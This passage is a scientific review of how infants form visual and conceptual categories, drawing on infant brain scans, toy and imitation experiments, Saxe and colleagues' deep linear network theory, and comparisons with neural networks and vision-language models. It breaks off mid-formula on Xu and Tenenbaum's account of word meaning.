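If infants form categories during a looking experiment, the experiment cannot show which categories they already had. O'Doherty and colleagues avoided much of this problem by scanning infants' brains while they watched a mixture of pictures in no systematic order. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. To hold the infants' attention, they played nursery rhymes through headphones and made each picture double in size over three seconds.

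The researchers scanned 130 infants at 2 months and about half that number at 9 months. After discarding scans with too much motion, they had data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds, which they compared with data from 17 adults. The 12 categories included cats, birds, squirrels, food, towels, fences and shopping carts, with three pictures of each from different viewpoints. The researchers left out faces because people may have specialised mechanisms for processing them.

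They then applied representational similarity analysis. Even at two months, pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns of activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, than pictures from different categories. The patterns for animals also tended to group apart from those for inanimate things. To test this, the researchers correlated the table from the brain with a model table that distinguished only animate from inanimate things.

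A simple correlation could mislead here because animals in pictures might share, say, a rounder outline. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which measures the agreement left after removing what other variables can explain. They controlled for size in the picture, elongation, colour and compactness. In the table, the first two rows give partial correlations with model tables, and the last two give the agreement between infants and adults.

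| Comparison | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral cortex: animate or inanimate | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| Ventral cortex: large or small inanimate things | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |
| Ventral cortex: agreement with adults | 0.577 | 0.654 | – |
| Lateral object areas: agreement with adults | 0.120 | 0.298 | – |

The distinction between animate and inanimate things is weak at two months, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.164 to 0.233, is well above zero. The distinction is much stronger by nine months. Infants do not show it in comparable looking experiments until about ten months, so the brain seems to carry the information long before it affects where they look.

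The lateral object areas, on the side of the brain, matured later than the ventral areas. In adults, they respond more to intact objects than to scrambled ones. In two-month-olds, the average patterns there from two halves of the group correlated at only 0.032, compared with 0.957 in adults. Poor scans can't easily explain this inconsistency, because the signal was about as clean there as in early visual areas, where the infants' patterns were very consistent. If categories developed one stage at a time along the visual pathway, O'Doherty and colleagues would have expected the lateral areas to mature before the ventral areas, which are further along it.

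The evidence for categories at two months applies to infants as a group, not to any one baby. The researchers compared responses across pairs of infants, and the average correlations in ventral cortex were all below 0.01. The pattern was still consistent, since the averages for the two halves of the group agreed well. But an infant's pattern at two months was no more similar to its own pattern at nine months than to another infant's.

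The four controls are also crude, because they do not capture texture, curvature or the presence of eyes, any of which could set animals apart. The rubber duck grouped with the animals at every age. A toy duck only looks animate, so this suggests that the brain was responding to how animals look. O'Doherty and colleagues counted the duck as animate when they mapped the results. They had also chosen the pictures partly because they produced strong and distinct responses in adults, which may make the categories seem clearer than they would be with everyday objects.

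### Learned in two months, or present at birth

O'Doherty and colleagues compared the infants with AlexNet, an early deep network for recognising pictures, both before and after it was trained. The trained network matched the brain better than the untrained one at every age. Its deeper layers, which respond to more complex properties, matched ventral cortex best. A version trained without labels gave similar results, which matters because nobody labels what a two-month-old sees.

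The match shows that a system can learn such an arrangement of categories from pictures, but not that the infants learned theirs that way. Evolution could have produced a similar arrangement, since an animal that has to recognise things benefits from the same distinctions. The untrained network is also a poor stand-in for a newborn brain, because its weights were random, unlike a newborn's connections. The trained networks had learned from large collections of sharp photographs, whereas the infants had had about two months of blurred vision with limited colour.

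O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that an innate responsiveness to categories may work together with learning. Scans of newborns would help answer it, and so might the researchers' planned comparison of preterm and full-term infants in their existing data. They counted age from the due date, so the 29 of the 130 younger infants who were born early had been seeing the world for longer than full-term infants of the same corrected age. If experience drives the categories, the preterm infants' categories should be more advanced, although time in intensive care could obscure the difference.

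Another study of infants' brains suggests a later and more gradual start. For *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity from the scalps of 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months. The infants saw a new grey picture about every quarter of a second. In one sequence, every fifth picture was a face and the rest came from other categories. A brain that responds to pictures in general produces a rhythm at the rate of the pictures, 4.286 per second. If it also responds differently to faces, it produces a second rhythm at a fifth of that rate.

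All the age groups showed the first rhythm. At 3 to 4 months, infants showed almost no response to particular categories, except a weak one to cars. A reliable response to faces appeared at 4 to 6 months, and responses to limbs, corridors and written characters at 6 to 8 months. Yan and colleagues also tested whether a program could identify the category an infant was viewing by comparing the infant's brain activity with the average for other infants. It correctly identified faces for 64 per cent of infants at 4 to 6 months and 93 per cent at 6 to 8 months, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. For every other category, it succeeded with fewer than 40 per cent of infants.

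The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. The second rhythm appears only if the brain responds to one category differently from all the others in a fast stream of pictures with cluttered backgrounds. Similarity analysis can detect a much fainter tendency for related pictures to produce similar patterns of brain activity. The categories also differed, since O'Doherty and colleagues left out faces and Yan and colleagues showed no animals. O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that the gradual development in earlier EEG studies may come from the lateral areas, which develop slowly.

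The speed at which pictures are shown could be another reason. *Acceleration of visual object categorization in the first year of life* describes EEG experiments at several presentation rates with infants aged 4 and 9 months, and links their ability to categorise objects to visual processing that gets faster with age. A three-month-old might group pictures that stay in view for three seconds but fail when they change four times a second.

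Yan and colleagues doubt that their method missed categories in the youngest infants, because it detected these infants' general response to pictures and worked with the same amount of data in older infants and adults. But a strong response to flickering pictures is much easier to detect than a faint difference between categories, and they had only 17 infants of that age. They also infer that infants learn these categories, because the categories emerge at different ages. Footage from head-mounted cameras gives this some support, since faces make up about a quarter of what infants see in their first three months and hands less than a tenth. However, parts of the brain can also mature at different times without any difference in experience.

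### Networks trained on one child's view

Aw and colleagues' network learned about motion from children's first-person video, and networks can also learn categories from similar video. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) examined two networks trained on about 200 hours of head-camera video from one child between 6 and 25 months old. The first, CVCL, learned to match 600,285 frames with transcripts of what adults were saying to the child. The second received no words and used DINO, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give matching outputs for altered versions of the same picture.

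The researchers wanted to know whether CVCL had formed categories for things that nobody had named in the recordings. They recorded how active each unit became for each picture in a large set. They then used CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of captioned internet pictures, to score how well each of 30,427 words fitted the same pictures. They labelled each unit with the word whose scores rose and fell most closely with its activity. One unit was labelled "rug", a word that never occurs in the speech in the training data.

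This procedure gives every unit a label, even one that responds to nothing in particular, and Ke and colleagues show some labels that are plainly wrong. They therefore added a test in which a program picks a rug out of four pictures by choosing the one that activates the "rug" unit most strongly. With this method, CVCL recognised objects outside its vocabulary. It also did better on familiar words than when it matched words to pictures as it was trained to. The test is somewhat lenient because the pictures used to label the units came from the same collection as those used to test them.

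The researchers compared CVCL with other networks by counting how many of the collection's 200 kinds of object had at least one unit with a matching label. CLIP and a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled internet photographs, both covered more than half. CVCL covered slightly less than half, and the DINO network also covered less than the two trained on internet pictures. A copy of CVCL with random weights in its visual layers still covered about 28 per cent, so much of CVCL's score may not come from the images it was trained on.

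In the early layers, which respond to simple visual properties, CVCL resembled the networks trained on internet pictures. It diverged from them in later layers, most of all in the final ones, and Ke and colleagues attribute this to a lack of varied high-level categories. One child's home contains many views of the same few rugs and chairs, while an internet collection contains thousands of different ones. The test pictures also showed single objects on a white background, which is closer to an internet photograph than to anything in the child's video.

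Speech shaped CVCL's visual layers throughout training, so it is also an imperfect model of learning before language, even when it picks out things that nobody named. The DINO network is a better comparison in this respect. But the child whose footage trained it was at least six months old and, like the child in Aw and colleagues' study, too old for the footage to show whether two months of a newborn's vision would be enough to produce the categories in the brain scans.

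## From broad categories to finer ones

Three-month-olds can tell cats from dogs in photographs, but when older infants handle toys, they separate animals from vehicles well before they separate dogs from rabbits. Psychologists call learning broad distinctions before narrow ones progressive differentiation. It seems to conflict with how children learn to talk, since they usually say "dog" before "animal". Some neural networks also learn broad distinctions first, and there is a mathematical proof of why this happens in one very simple kind of network.

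### What infants do with toys

In *Concept formation in infancy*, Mandler and McDonough (1993) reported object examination experiments in which infants separated animals from vehicles less clearly at 7 months than at 9 or 11. The infants did not distinguish dogs from rabbits, or even from fish. Poor eyesight can't explain the failure with dogs and fish, because the toys looked very different. But not every narrow distinction came late, since infants did separate cars from aeroplanes and motorcycles, and 11-month-olds distinguished cats from dogs in the later experiments.

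In *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level* (2000), Mandler and McDonough used imitation to test when children learn what is specific to narrower categories. The experimenter put a plate in a toy sink, said "Wash the dishes!", and took the sink away. The child then got the plate, a different sink and a bathtub. In other tests, children could choose between a chair and a toilet for sitting at a table, or between a hairbrush and a toothbrush for brushing hair. Children played with the objects before each demonstration so that the researchers could measure any existing preference. The table shows how often children first chose the right or the wrong object after the demonstration. The figures do not add up to 100 per cent because some children did not perform the action.

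| Objects | 14 months: right / wrong | 19 months: right / wrong | 24 months: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household things | about 30% / 41% | 69% / 25% | 75% / 25% |
| Vehicles | 32% / 7% | 82% / 13% | 88% / 7% |
| Animals | 50% / 13% | 50% / 50% | 82% / 7% |

The household results show the clearest progress. At 14 months, children were at least as likely to wash the plate in the bathtub as in the sink. They understood the task, because when the two objects differed more, they chose the right one 66 per cent of the time and the wrong one 12 per cent.

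The animal results are harder to interpret. Mandler and McDonough conclude that 14-month-olds did not yet distinguish the animals, and describe them putting both rabbits and birds into a nest. But these children's first choices favoured the right animal by 50 per cent to 13, a better result than the 19-month-olds'. Each child had only two animal tests, and the household experiment had only eight children at each age, so a few choices can change such averages a lot. The figures are good evidence that children distinguish these animals by 24 months, but weak evidence about when they start.

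Earlier experiments by the same researchers also suggest that concepts of particular animals come late. At 19 months, children made a goose chew a bone as readily as they made a dog chew one, although by then they preferred a cup to a frying pan for drinking and a bed to a bathtub for sleeping. Children use cups and beds every day, and few have watched a goose eat, so some of this difference may come from experience. The broad category is also sometimes narrower than "animal". After watching a dog drink, 14-month-olds preferred to give the cup to another dog rather than a bird, but showed no preference between another dog and a cat. They may have been thinking of something like a land animal.

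Mandler (2008), in *On the Birth and Growth of Concepts*, argues that infants of 7 to 11 months who see a dog think of it only as an animal, and think of a cup only as a container. In her view, they form narrower concepts by dividing the broad ones, so they at first apply whatever they learn about dogs to animals in general, which would explain the geese with bones. Mandler adds that people with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of what things are, may forget how dogs differ from cats but still regard both as animals. This is consistent with her view, but adults don't necessarily lose knowledge in the reverse order that children acquire it.

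### Why children say "dog" first

In 1976, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that one level in a hierarchy of categories, the basic level, has a special status. Basic-level categories such as chair lie between broad, or superordinate, categories such as furniture and narrow, or subordinate, ones such as kitchen chair. People learn basic-level names sooner, prefer to use them, and are quicker to confirm that a picture shows a chair than that it shows furniture. Rosch's group also asked children aged three and over to sort pictures. Even those in their first year of school had difficulty sorting them into clothing, furniture and vehicles. Many psychologists concluded that basic-level concepts are the first that children form.

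Mandler objects that the sorting test did not isolate the basic level. Shirts, chairs and cars belong to different basic-level categories, but also to different broad ones, so a child might separate them because shirts resemble one another or because clothing is so unlike furniture. A fairer test would ask the child to separate dogs from cats, which belong to the same broad category. Five-year-olds can also name shirts and trousers when asked for examples of clothing, so their trouble with broad categories may come from the sorting task.

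This criticism does not affect the evidence from naming. But naming tests involve older children, and a child can treat animals differently from vehicles for a year or more before learning a word for either. For this reason, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, think the two orders are compatible. They add that some names are more common than others. If adults say "dog" far more often than "animal", a child will probably learn "dog" first, whichever concept formed earlier.

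Frequency doesn't fully explain why people learn the basic level first, though, because they often still do when experimenters invent the categories and control how often people meet each name. Broad categories don't always come first in perception, either. *Infants rapid learning about self propelled objects* (2017) notes that infants of 3 to 4 months form both narrow and broad categories from photographs, and that psychologists disagree about what defines these categories for them. Brain scans also show a division between animate and inanimate things at two months. The case for progressive differentiation therefore depends much more on what infants do with objects than on what they can see.

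### Networks that divide the living world

In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a network that learned to produce the properties of a given plant or animal. They recorded the activity of its hidden units during training to see which items it represented as similar. At first, all the items produced similar patterns. The patterns for animals and plants diverged first, then those for birds and fish and for trees and flowers, and finally those for individual items. Nobody had given the network this hierarchy or specified which distinctions it should learn first.

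The network was too complicated for anyone to prove why it behaved this way, or whether the result depended on the particular examples. Saxe and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version, a deep linear network. Each item has its own input unit, which is 1 for that item and 0 for all others (one-hot coding). One layer of weights connects the input units to hidden units, and a second connects the hidden units to output units, one for each property. The units are linear, meaning they pass on the sum of their weighted inputs unchanged.

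Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so a network with a single layer of weights could compute everything this one can. The extra layer changes only how the network learns.

Training begins from small random weights and reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual properties. Saxe and colleagues track its progress using singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into simpler tables called modes. Each mode combines a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties. One mode might pair the contrast between animals and plants with the contrast between moving and having roots. A mode's strength, s, is larger when more items and properties follow its pattern.

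The network learns each mode almost independently. Let c be how strongly the first layer carries a mode and d how strongly the second layer does, so that their product, a = cd, is how much of the mode the network has learned. Under gradient descent,

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where τ is a time constant set by the step size and the number of examples. Each layer's rate of change depends on the strength of the other layer. If both start small and about equal, the two equations combine into one:

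τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

When a is close to zero, so is its rate of growth. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches s. Integrating gives the time to get from a₀ to a₁:

t = (τ/2s) ln[a₁(s − a₀) ÷ (a₀(s − a₁))]

If a mode starts at a small value ε and counts as learned when it is within ε of s, this becomes approximately

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Because s is in the denominator, the network learns strong modes sooner. The logarithm only slightly offsets this. If the initial weights are very small, a mode stays near zero for most of training and then rises abruptly. Saxe and colleagues compare this with the long plateaus and sudden reorganisations that psychologists have described in children.

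With a single layer of weights, a mode's learned strength b follows a different equation:

τ db/dt = s − b

The rate of change no longer depends on how much the network has already learned, so even a mode that starts at zero grows immediately. A mode twice as strong grows twice as fast but has twice as far to go, so all the modes reach half their final strength at the same moment. The network therefore does not learn broad distinctions first.

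To explain why broad distinctions are the strong ones, Saxe and colleagues generated properties from a branching tree. Each property is present or absent at the root and has a small chance of flipping at every branch, so items that share a recent branch point have more properties in common. They proved that in tables generated this way, distinctions near the root are stronger than those near the tips. If every branch point has the same number of branches, learning time grows exponentially with the number of levels from the root. A deep linear network must therefore learn such a hierarchy from broad distinctions to finer ones.

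### A worked example

This example uses four items and seven properties, much like the small data set in the paper. All four items grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
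| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strengths can be calculated from the number of properties that each pair of items shares. Every item shares three properties with itself, two with the other item of its kind and one with each of the remaining two. The square of a mode's strength is the sum of these counts, with a minus sign for items on the opposite side of the contrast. The mode that all four items share gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The contrast between animals and plants gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each give 3 − 2 = 1. The next table sets ε at 0.01. Its last column shows how much each mode, once learned, adds to the network's prediction that a salmon can fly.

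| Mode | Strength s | Learning time, two layers | Learning time, one layer | Adds to "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ | +0.25 |
| Animals or plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ | +0.25 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ | −0.5 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ | 0 |

The two-layer network first learns what the items have in common, then the difference between animals and plants, and finally the individual items. The one-layer network learns all of these in about the same time, and its strongest mode takes slightly longer than the others to come within 0.01 of its final value, which is larger.

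The salmon in the table cannot fly, yet for a while the two-layer network predicts more and more strongly that it can. One item in four flies, so the first mode alone sets the prediction for every item to 0.25. Half the animals fly, so the second mode raises the prediction for the salmon to 0.5. The third mode separates the salmon from the canary and brings the salmon's prediction back to 0.

The prediction would reach 0.5 only if the network finished learning each mode before starting the next. With ε at 0.01, the modes overlap, so the prediction peaks at about 0.30, at 1.8τ. With ε at 0.0001, it peaks at about 0.43. In the one-layer network, the three contributions grow in proportion and always cancel out.

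Saxe and colleagues compare the network's temporary error about salmon with false beliefs that children hold for a time, such as that worms have bones. Probably no one taught them this, and they have not seen bones in a worm. If children simply collected facts one by one, it would be hard to explain why they become more confident of a falsehood. In the network, the error about salmon is a side effect of the fastest way to improve predictions about everything, and the total error never rises.

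The parallel is only qualitative, because Saxe and colleagues did not fit the model to children's answers. A child might instead make the same mistake by reasoning that worms are animals and that animals have bones. Researchers could test the model's prediction that false beliefs last longer when the broad distinction that causes them is much stronger than the narrow one that corrects them.

A similar calculation describes how far the network extends a new fact. Suppose it learns that canaries have some new property, and only the weights from the hidden units to that property change. The network then predicts the property for other items according to how similar their hidden activity is to the canary's. After it has learned only the first mode, the prediction is 1 for every item. After the second, it is still 1 for the salmon but only 0.21 for the oak. Once the network has learned everything,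 it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. Children show a similar narrowing. They give bones to geese at 19 months, but at 24 months they keep most actions to the right animal.

### Typical members and coherent categories

The modes also provide a measure of typicality. In each mode, every item has a number for its position in the pattern, and Saxe and colleagues take the size of this number as the item's typicality. Every property has a number too, and together these form the category's prototype. Apart from a scaling constant,

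typicality of an item = sum of (prototype weight × property value) ÷ s

prototype weight of a property = sum of (typicality × property value) ÷ s

In an invented table, a robin, a sparrow and a penguin all have feathers, but only the robin and the sparrow fly. In the strongest mode, the robin and the sparrow each score 0.66 and the penguin 0.37, while feathers have a weight of 0.79 and flying 0.62. Earlier theories also used weighted sums of properties, but researchers often chose the weights with the category already in mind, whereas here the weights follow from the whole table.

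Typical items produce a stronger response in the network, which could explain why people confirm more quickly that a sparrow is a bird than that a penguin is. But the stronger response follows directly from the definition of typicality, so it does not show that the network's typicality values match people's ratings, and Saxe and colleagues did not compare the two.

The two formulas depend on each other, as do the questions of which things are dogs and which properties matter for dogs. Knowing the properties helps a learner identify dogs, but the learner has to know which things are dogs to find out which properties matter. The network avoids this circle by learning both patterns together. Whether it succeeds depends on how strongly the category stands out from everything else.

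To make this precise, Saxe and colleagues consider a table of N<sub>o</sub> objects and N<sub>f</sub> properties. It contains a category of K<sub>o</sub> objects that tend to share K<sub>f</sub> properties. Each of these properties occurs with probability p in members of the category, while everything else in the table occurs with a lower probability, q. The category's coherence is

C = [(p − q)² ÷ q(1 − q)] × K<sub>o</sub>K<sub>f</sub> ÷ √(N<sub>o</sub>N<sub>f</sub>)

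When C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. Above 1, it learns the category better as C rises. The threshold is exact for very large tables. This result gives some support to the intuition that dogs form a better category than red things that cannot swim, since dogs share many properties.

The paper's example has 1,000 objects and 1,600 properties, with a category of 40 objects and 40 properties. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the first part of the formula equals 1 and C is about 1.26. Saxe and colleagues say that the network can easily learn such a category. But their own formula gives a correlation of only about 0.43 between the pattern of properties the network learns and the true one. So the network can detect a small category in noisy data, but may learn its properties only roughly.

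### How far the theory reaches

The theory's default prediction is that the broadest categories win, as they do in the toy experiments but not in naming. Saxe and colleagues show that a different pattern of similarity can give the basic level an advantage. In their analysis, the square of a contrast's strength is

s² = total similarity to items in the same category − total similarity to items in the neighbouring category

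For example, a dataset might contain two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to the other member of its pair, and 0 to anything in the other kingdom. If the similarity is 0.5 between a bird and a fish, and also between a tree and a flower, s² is 2.8 for the contrast between animals and plants and 0.8 for the contrast between birds and fish. If the similarity is −0.5 instead, the two values swap, and the network learns to distinguish birds from fish before it learns to distinguish animals from plants.

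A negative similarity means that birds tend to have the properties fish lack, and vice versa. It cannot arise in a table of ones and zeros like the one above, because two items can't share fewer than zero properties. Similarity can be negative only if the absence of a property also counts as evidence. Saxe and colleagues show that this pattern would produce a basic-level advantage, but they do not measure whether real birds and fish differ in this way.

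The theory can predict that children learn either broad or finer categories first, so it explains their development only if someone measures the properties they encounter. With the same table of properties, it cannot predict both that infants learn animals first and that older children learn birds first. Either children's experience must change as they grow, or naming must depend on something else. Infants may learn mainly from how things move, and older children more from shape and from what adults tell them, but the theory does not predict this shift.

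The choice of properties also matters. Saxe and colleagues add one property, perhaps being brightly coloured, to the canary and the rose. The network still separates animals from plants, but its next strongest contrast now groups the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, even though the salmon's own properties have not changed. A researcher who lists the properties in advance therefore decides much of what the network will learn, and an infant receives no such list. Rakison and Lupyan's model had a similar limitation.

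One-hot coding also removes information about how similar items look, so the network represents a canary as no more like a salmon than like an oak until it has learned their properties. Saxe and colleagues show that more complex inputs would not change the result, as long as the inputs for different items were uncorrelated. But infants can see that two dogs look much more alike than a dog and a car do. The proof also assumes small, balanced initial weights, so it does not describe a learner that starts with substantial knowledge. If infants start with something like core cognition, the formula may give the wrong learning times.

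The model is also limited more generally by its linear units, which cannot learn a rule in which one property matters only when another is present. Saxe and colleagues say that it does not cover reasoning about causes or how meaning depends on context. Rogers and McClelland's nonlinear network also learns broad categories before narrower ones, which suggests that this order does not depend on linearity. However, similar behaviour in two small networks does not show that large ones learn the same way.

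Mandler's account predicts the same order for a different reason. She thinks infants build their first concepts from kinds of motion that all animals share. In the network, broad distinctions come first because many properties vary together. Researchers could compare the two explanations by showing infants made-up creatures that share many visible properties within each narrow group but only a way of moving within each broad group. If infants still learned the broad groups first, the number of shared properties could not be the reason.

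### Evidence from larger networks

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the theory to networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context, and records whether the word ever follows that context in the training text. They subtract the average from each column, then split the table into modes as before. With simple sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest mode separated plants from animals, and the next helped to separate mammals from other animals. Combining a few modes picked out narrower groups, such as cats within mammals.

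The paper's mathematical argument also implies that networks learn the stronger modes faster. But it assumes that training can adjust the representation of each context freely, whereas a real language model has to compute it from the words. It also replaces the usual measure of error with squared error so that the earlier equations apply. The work shows how predicting words could produce a broad-to-narrow order, but it does not directly test that order in a large language model.

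*ExpertLens* (2025) examined the Pythia language models, which have many published training checkpoints. It identified units that respond selectively to a concept, which it called experts. For each domain, it counted how many of the experts shared by narrower concepts, such as "dog", were also experts for the broader concept, such as "animal". In the largest model tested, a large proportion were. As a check, it also paired broad concepts with unrelated narrow ones, such as "animal" with "sock", "shirt" and "jeans".

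The study reports a statistically significant relation at every checkpoint except the first. This suggests the models represent dogs as a kind of animal from early in training, but it does not show which concept they learned first. A network that first learned about animals and then divided them into kinds could end up with the same shared units as one that first learned about dogs, cats and horses and then grouped them as animals.

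*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares networks trained to sort photographs into only eight classes with networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The eight-class networks matched people's judgements of similarity better for every kind of object tested, including animals, food, tools and vehicles.

In one version, the researchers defined the eight classes by three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes matched human brain activity about as well as those trained on 1,000 classes, and matched people's judgements better. Apparently a network can learn to arrange objects roughly as people do without learning to name them precisely. But these networks were not trained on the narrow classes, so the result cannot show which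 level they would have learned first.

To test directly whether broad categories come before narrow ones, researchers would have to record when each distinction appears as a network learns both. One report describes the opposite order in language models, from narrow to broad.

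## How words shape and extend categories

Infants group pictures and toys before they know any names for them, and some networks form categories without labels, so categorisation does not require words. But words may change which categories a learner forms. In an example from *Timing matters*, a bonnet and a boater look quite different, but a child who hears both called "hat" has a reason to group them. The child must also work out what else a new name applies to. From about six months, infants look towards the right object when a parent says certain familiar nouns, and over the next few years they learn hundreds of words.

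### Grouping things that share a name

Sandra Waxman and her colleagues proposed that names act as "invitations to form categories". *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* describes their tests of this idea with infants aged 6 to 15 months. In a typical experiment, the infants saw a series of dinosaurs. Some heard "Look, it's a toma!", some heard a phrase without a name, such as "Look at this!", and others heard a sequence of tones. The experimenters then showed them a new dinosaur and something from another category, such as a fish. Only the infants who had heard the name looked longer at the fish.

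On a rival view, a name is just one more property that the objects share. If every dinosaur comes with the sound "toma", the dinosaurs share that sound as well as their long tails, so they seem more alike. Rakison and Lupyan represented names this way in their network, as extra numbers in its input. The two views often make the same predictions. According to *Effects of Linguistic Labels on Visual Attention in Children and Young Adults*, infants of 3 to 13 months often form one category when several objects share a name, but form several categories or treat the objects as individuals when the names differ. This would happen if infants took each name to stand for a kind, but also if different sounds made the objects seem less alike.

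Comparisons between names and tones are also ambiguous. Infants can form categories in silence, so the tones may have made the task harder, rather than the names making it easier. *Speech Facilitates the Categorization of Motions in 9-Month-Old Infants* describes the earliest such comparison, in which infants saw drawings of one kind of animal, such as pigs. At the end, they preferred an animal of another kind, and did so more strongly after a name than after a tone. Christopher Robinson and Vladimir Sloutsky suggested that sounds compete with pictures for an infant's attention, and that unfamiliar sounds compete more strongly than speech. This could explain the results with tones, but it explains less convincingly why "Look at this!" did not help, since that phrase is also ordinary speech.

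Comparing infants who hear a name with infants who hear nothing is a more direct test of whether names help. *Categorization in infancy* reports an experiment that made this comparison and recorded which parts of each object the infants looked at. Infants formed the category with or without a name, and the evidence that the name helped them was weak. However, infants who heard a name kept their attention on the objects better and concentrated on the parts that all the objects had in common.

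If a name is only another shared property, a distinctive action might help infants learn a category as well as a word does. In *Words and arbitrary actions in early object categorization*, Bothe, Trouillet and colleagues (2024) showed 90 infants eight videos of objects from a single category, presented with a word, an arbitrary action performed on the objects, or both. Infants in the word group and the action group looked less as the series went on, which suggests that both groups became used to the category. The researchers found only weak evidence that words had an advantage.

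These experiments make it likely that a shared name directs infants' attention to what objects have in common. They give less support to the stronger claim that infants already understand names as standing for kinds, because looking times alone can't show whether an infant takes "toma" to refer to a kind of animal or merely notices the repeated sound.

### Extending a name by shape

Older children have clearer expectations about names. If an experimenter calls an unfamiliar object a "dax", these children tend to use the name for other things of the same shape, even when the colour, size or texture is different. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias. Children might learn it from their first nouns, many of which, such as "ball" and "spoon", refer to things that are alike in shape.

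Linda Smith and her colleagues tested this explanation in a 2002 training study. Over seven weeks, they taught 17-month-olds made-up names for categories of objects that matched in shape. By the end, the children extended other new names by shape, even to objects they had never seen before. They had also learned more object names outside the laboratory than untrained children had. Learning a few particular names had apparently taught them something about object names in general, which made later names easier to learn. The groups were small, though, so the effect on everyday vocabulary needs more evidence.

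Networks can show a similar effect. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, cite earlier work in which simple networks developed a shape bias from as few as three or four examples and then learned more efficiently. But some networks that learned to classify internet photographs relied more on texture than on shape.

Qiu and Leong compared 24 children aged 5 to 7 with a convolutional network, a common type of neural network for processing images that applies the same weights at every position. The task was to learn invented categories, such as "modis", defined by shape, surface pattern or size. The children saw six pairs of pictures, each pair for six seconds. The experimenter labeled one, three or all six pairs with phrases such as "These are both modis" or "Only this is a modi". For the rest, she said "Look at these!" The children then picked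 out the modis from 12 new pictures.

The researchers also varied how easily the children could compare the pictures in a pair. In the easier version, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the property that defined the category. In the harder version, they differed in other ways too. The table shows the average scores when only one of the six pairs had a label.

| Defining property | Children, easier pairs | Network, easier pairs | Children, harder pairs | Network, harder pairs |
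|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 79% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 81% | 72% |
| Size | 69% | 91% | 56% | 100% |

Children did worst on size, and extra labels made no reliable difference to their performance overall. The network did best on size and worst on shape, where it scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing when it had one label. With six labels, it reached 80 per cent on shape in the easier version but stayed at 60 per cent in the harder one.

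The children and the network did not learn under equal conditions. The children had years of experience with names and objects, while the network learned only from the pictures in the experiment. But only the network received information about whether the two objects in an unlabelled pair belonged to the same category. Each of the children's averages also comes from only about eight scores, because 24 children did six tasks each across 18 combinations of conditions. The opposite rankings of shape and size are probably real, but the percentages are imprecise.

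Larger models that learn from both pictures and text treat shape more as people do. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these vision-language models with pictures of 90 things. A third were familiar, a third entirely invented, and a third mixtures, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster. The researchers gave each thing a made-up name, then altered the pictures in up to 20 steps. They showed a model the original with its name, then an altered version, and asked it to rate from 1 to 7 whether the name could apply to both. Thirty adults rated a sample of the same pairs.

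People and models both lowered their ratings most when an alteration removed parts, added parts or deformed the shape. Changes of colour or size had almost no effect on most of the models. But the models extended names much too widely. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, meaning they disagreed, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. One model, Qwen2-VL, even gave a rating of 6 for 30 per cent of pairs of completely different objects. Some of the apparent generalisation may therefore be a tendency to agree regardless of the question.

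In another test, the models had to supply the name themselves. They used the made-up name least often for familiar things, such as a chair the researchers had called a "blomwich". This resembles mutual exclusivity, children's tendency to assume that each thing has only one name and that a new word refers to something they cannot yet name. But the cause may differ. A child can use the assumption to work out which of two objects a speaker means, whereas a model may use "chair" only because that word so often accompanied chairs in its training data. The researchers compared the models with adults, and all five models now have successors, so the results are weak evidence of how children or the best current models would respond.

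### How widely a name applies

The shape bias does not determine how broad a category a name refers to. A child who sees a Dalmatian called a "fep" could take the word to mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum published a theory of how a few examples can settle the matter. They assume that a speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers. In a category of a given size, each member then has a probability of 1/size of being the example. For n independent examples that all belong to the category,

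likelihood = (1 ÷ size)ⁿ

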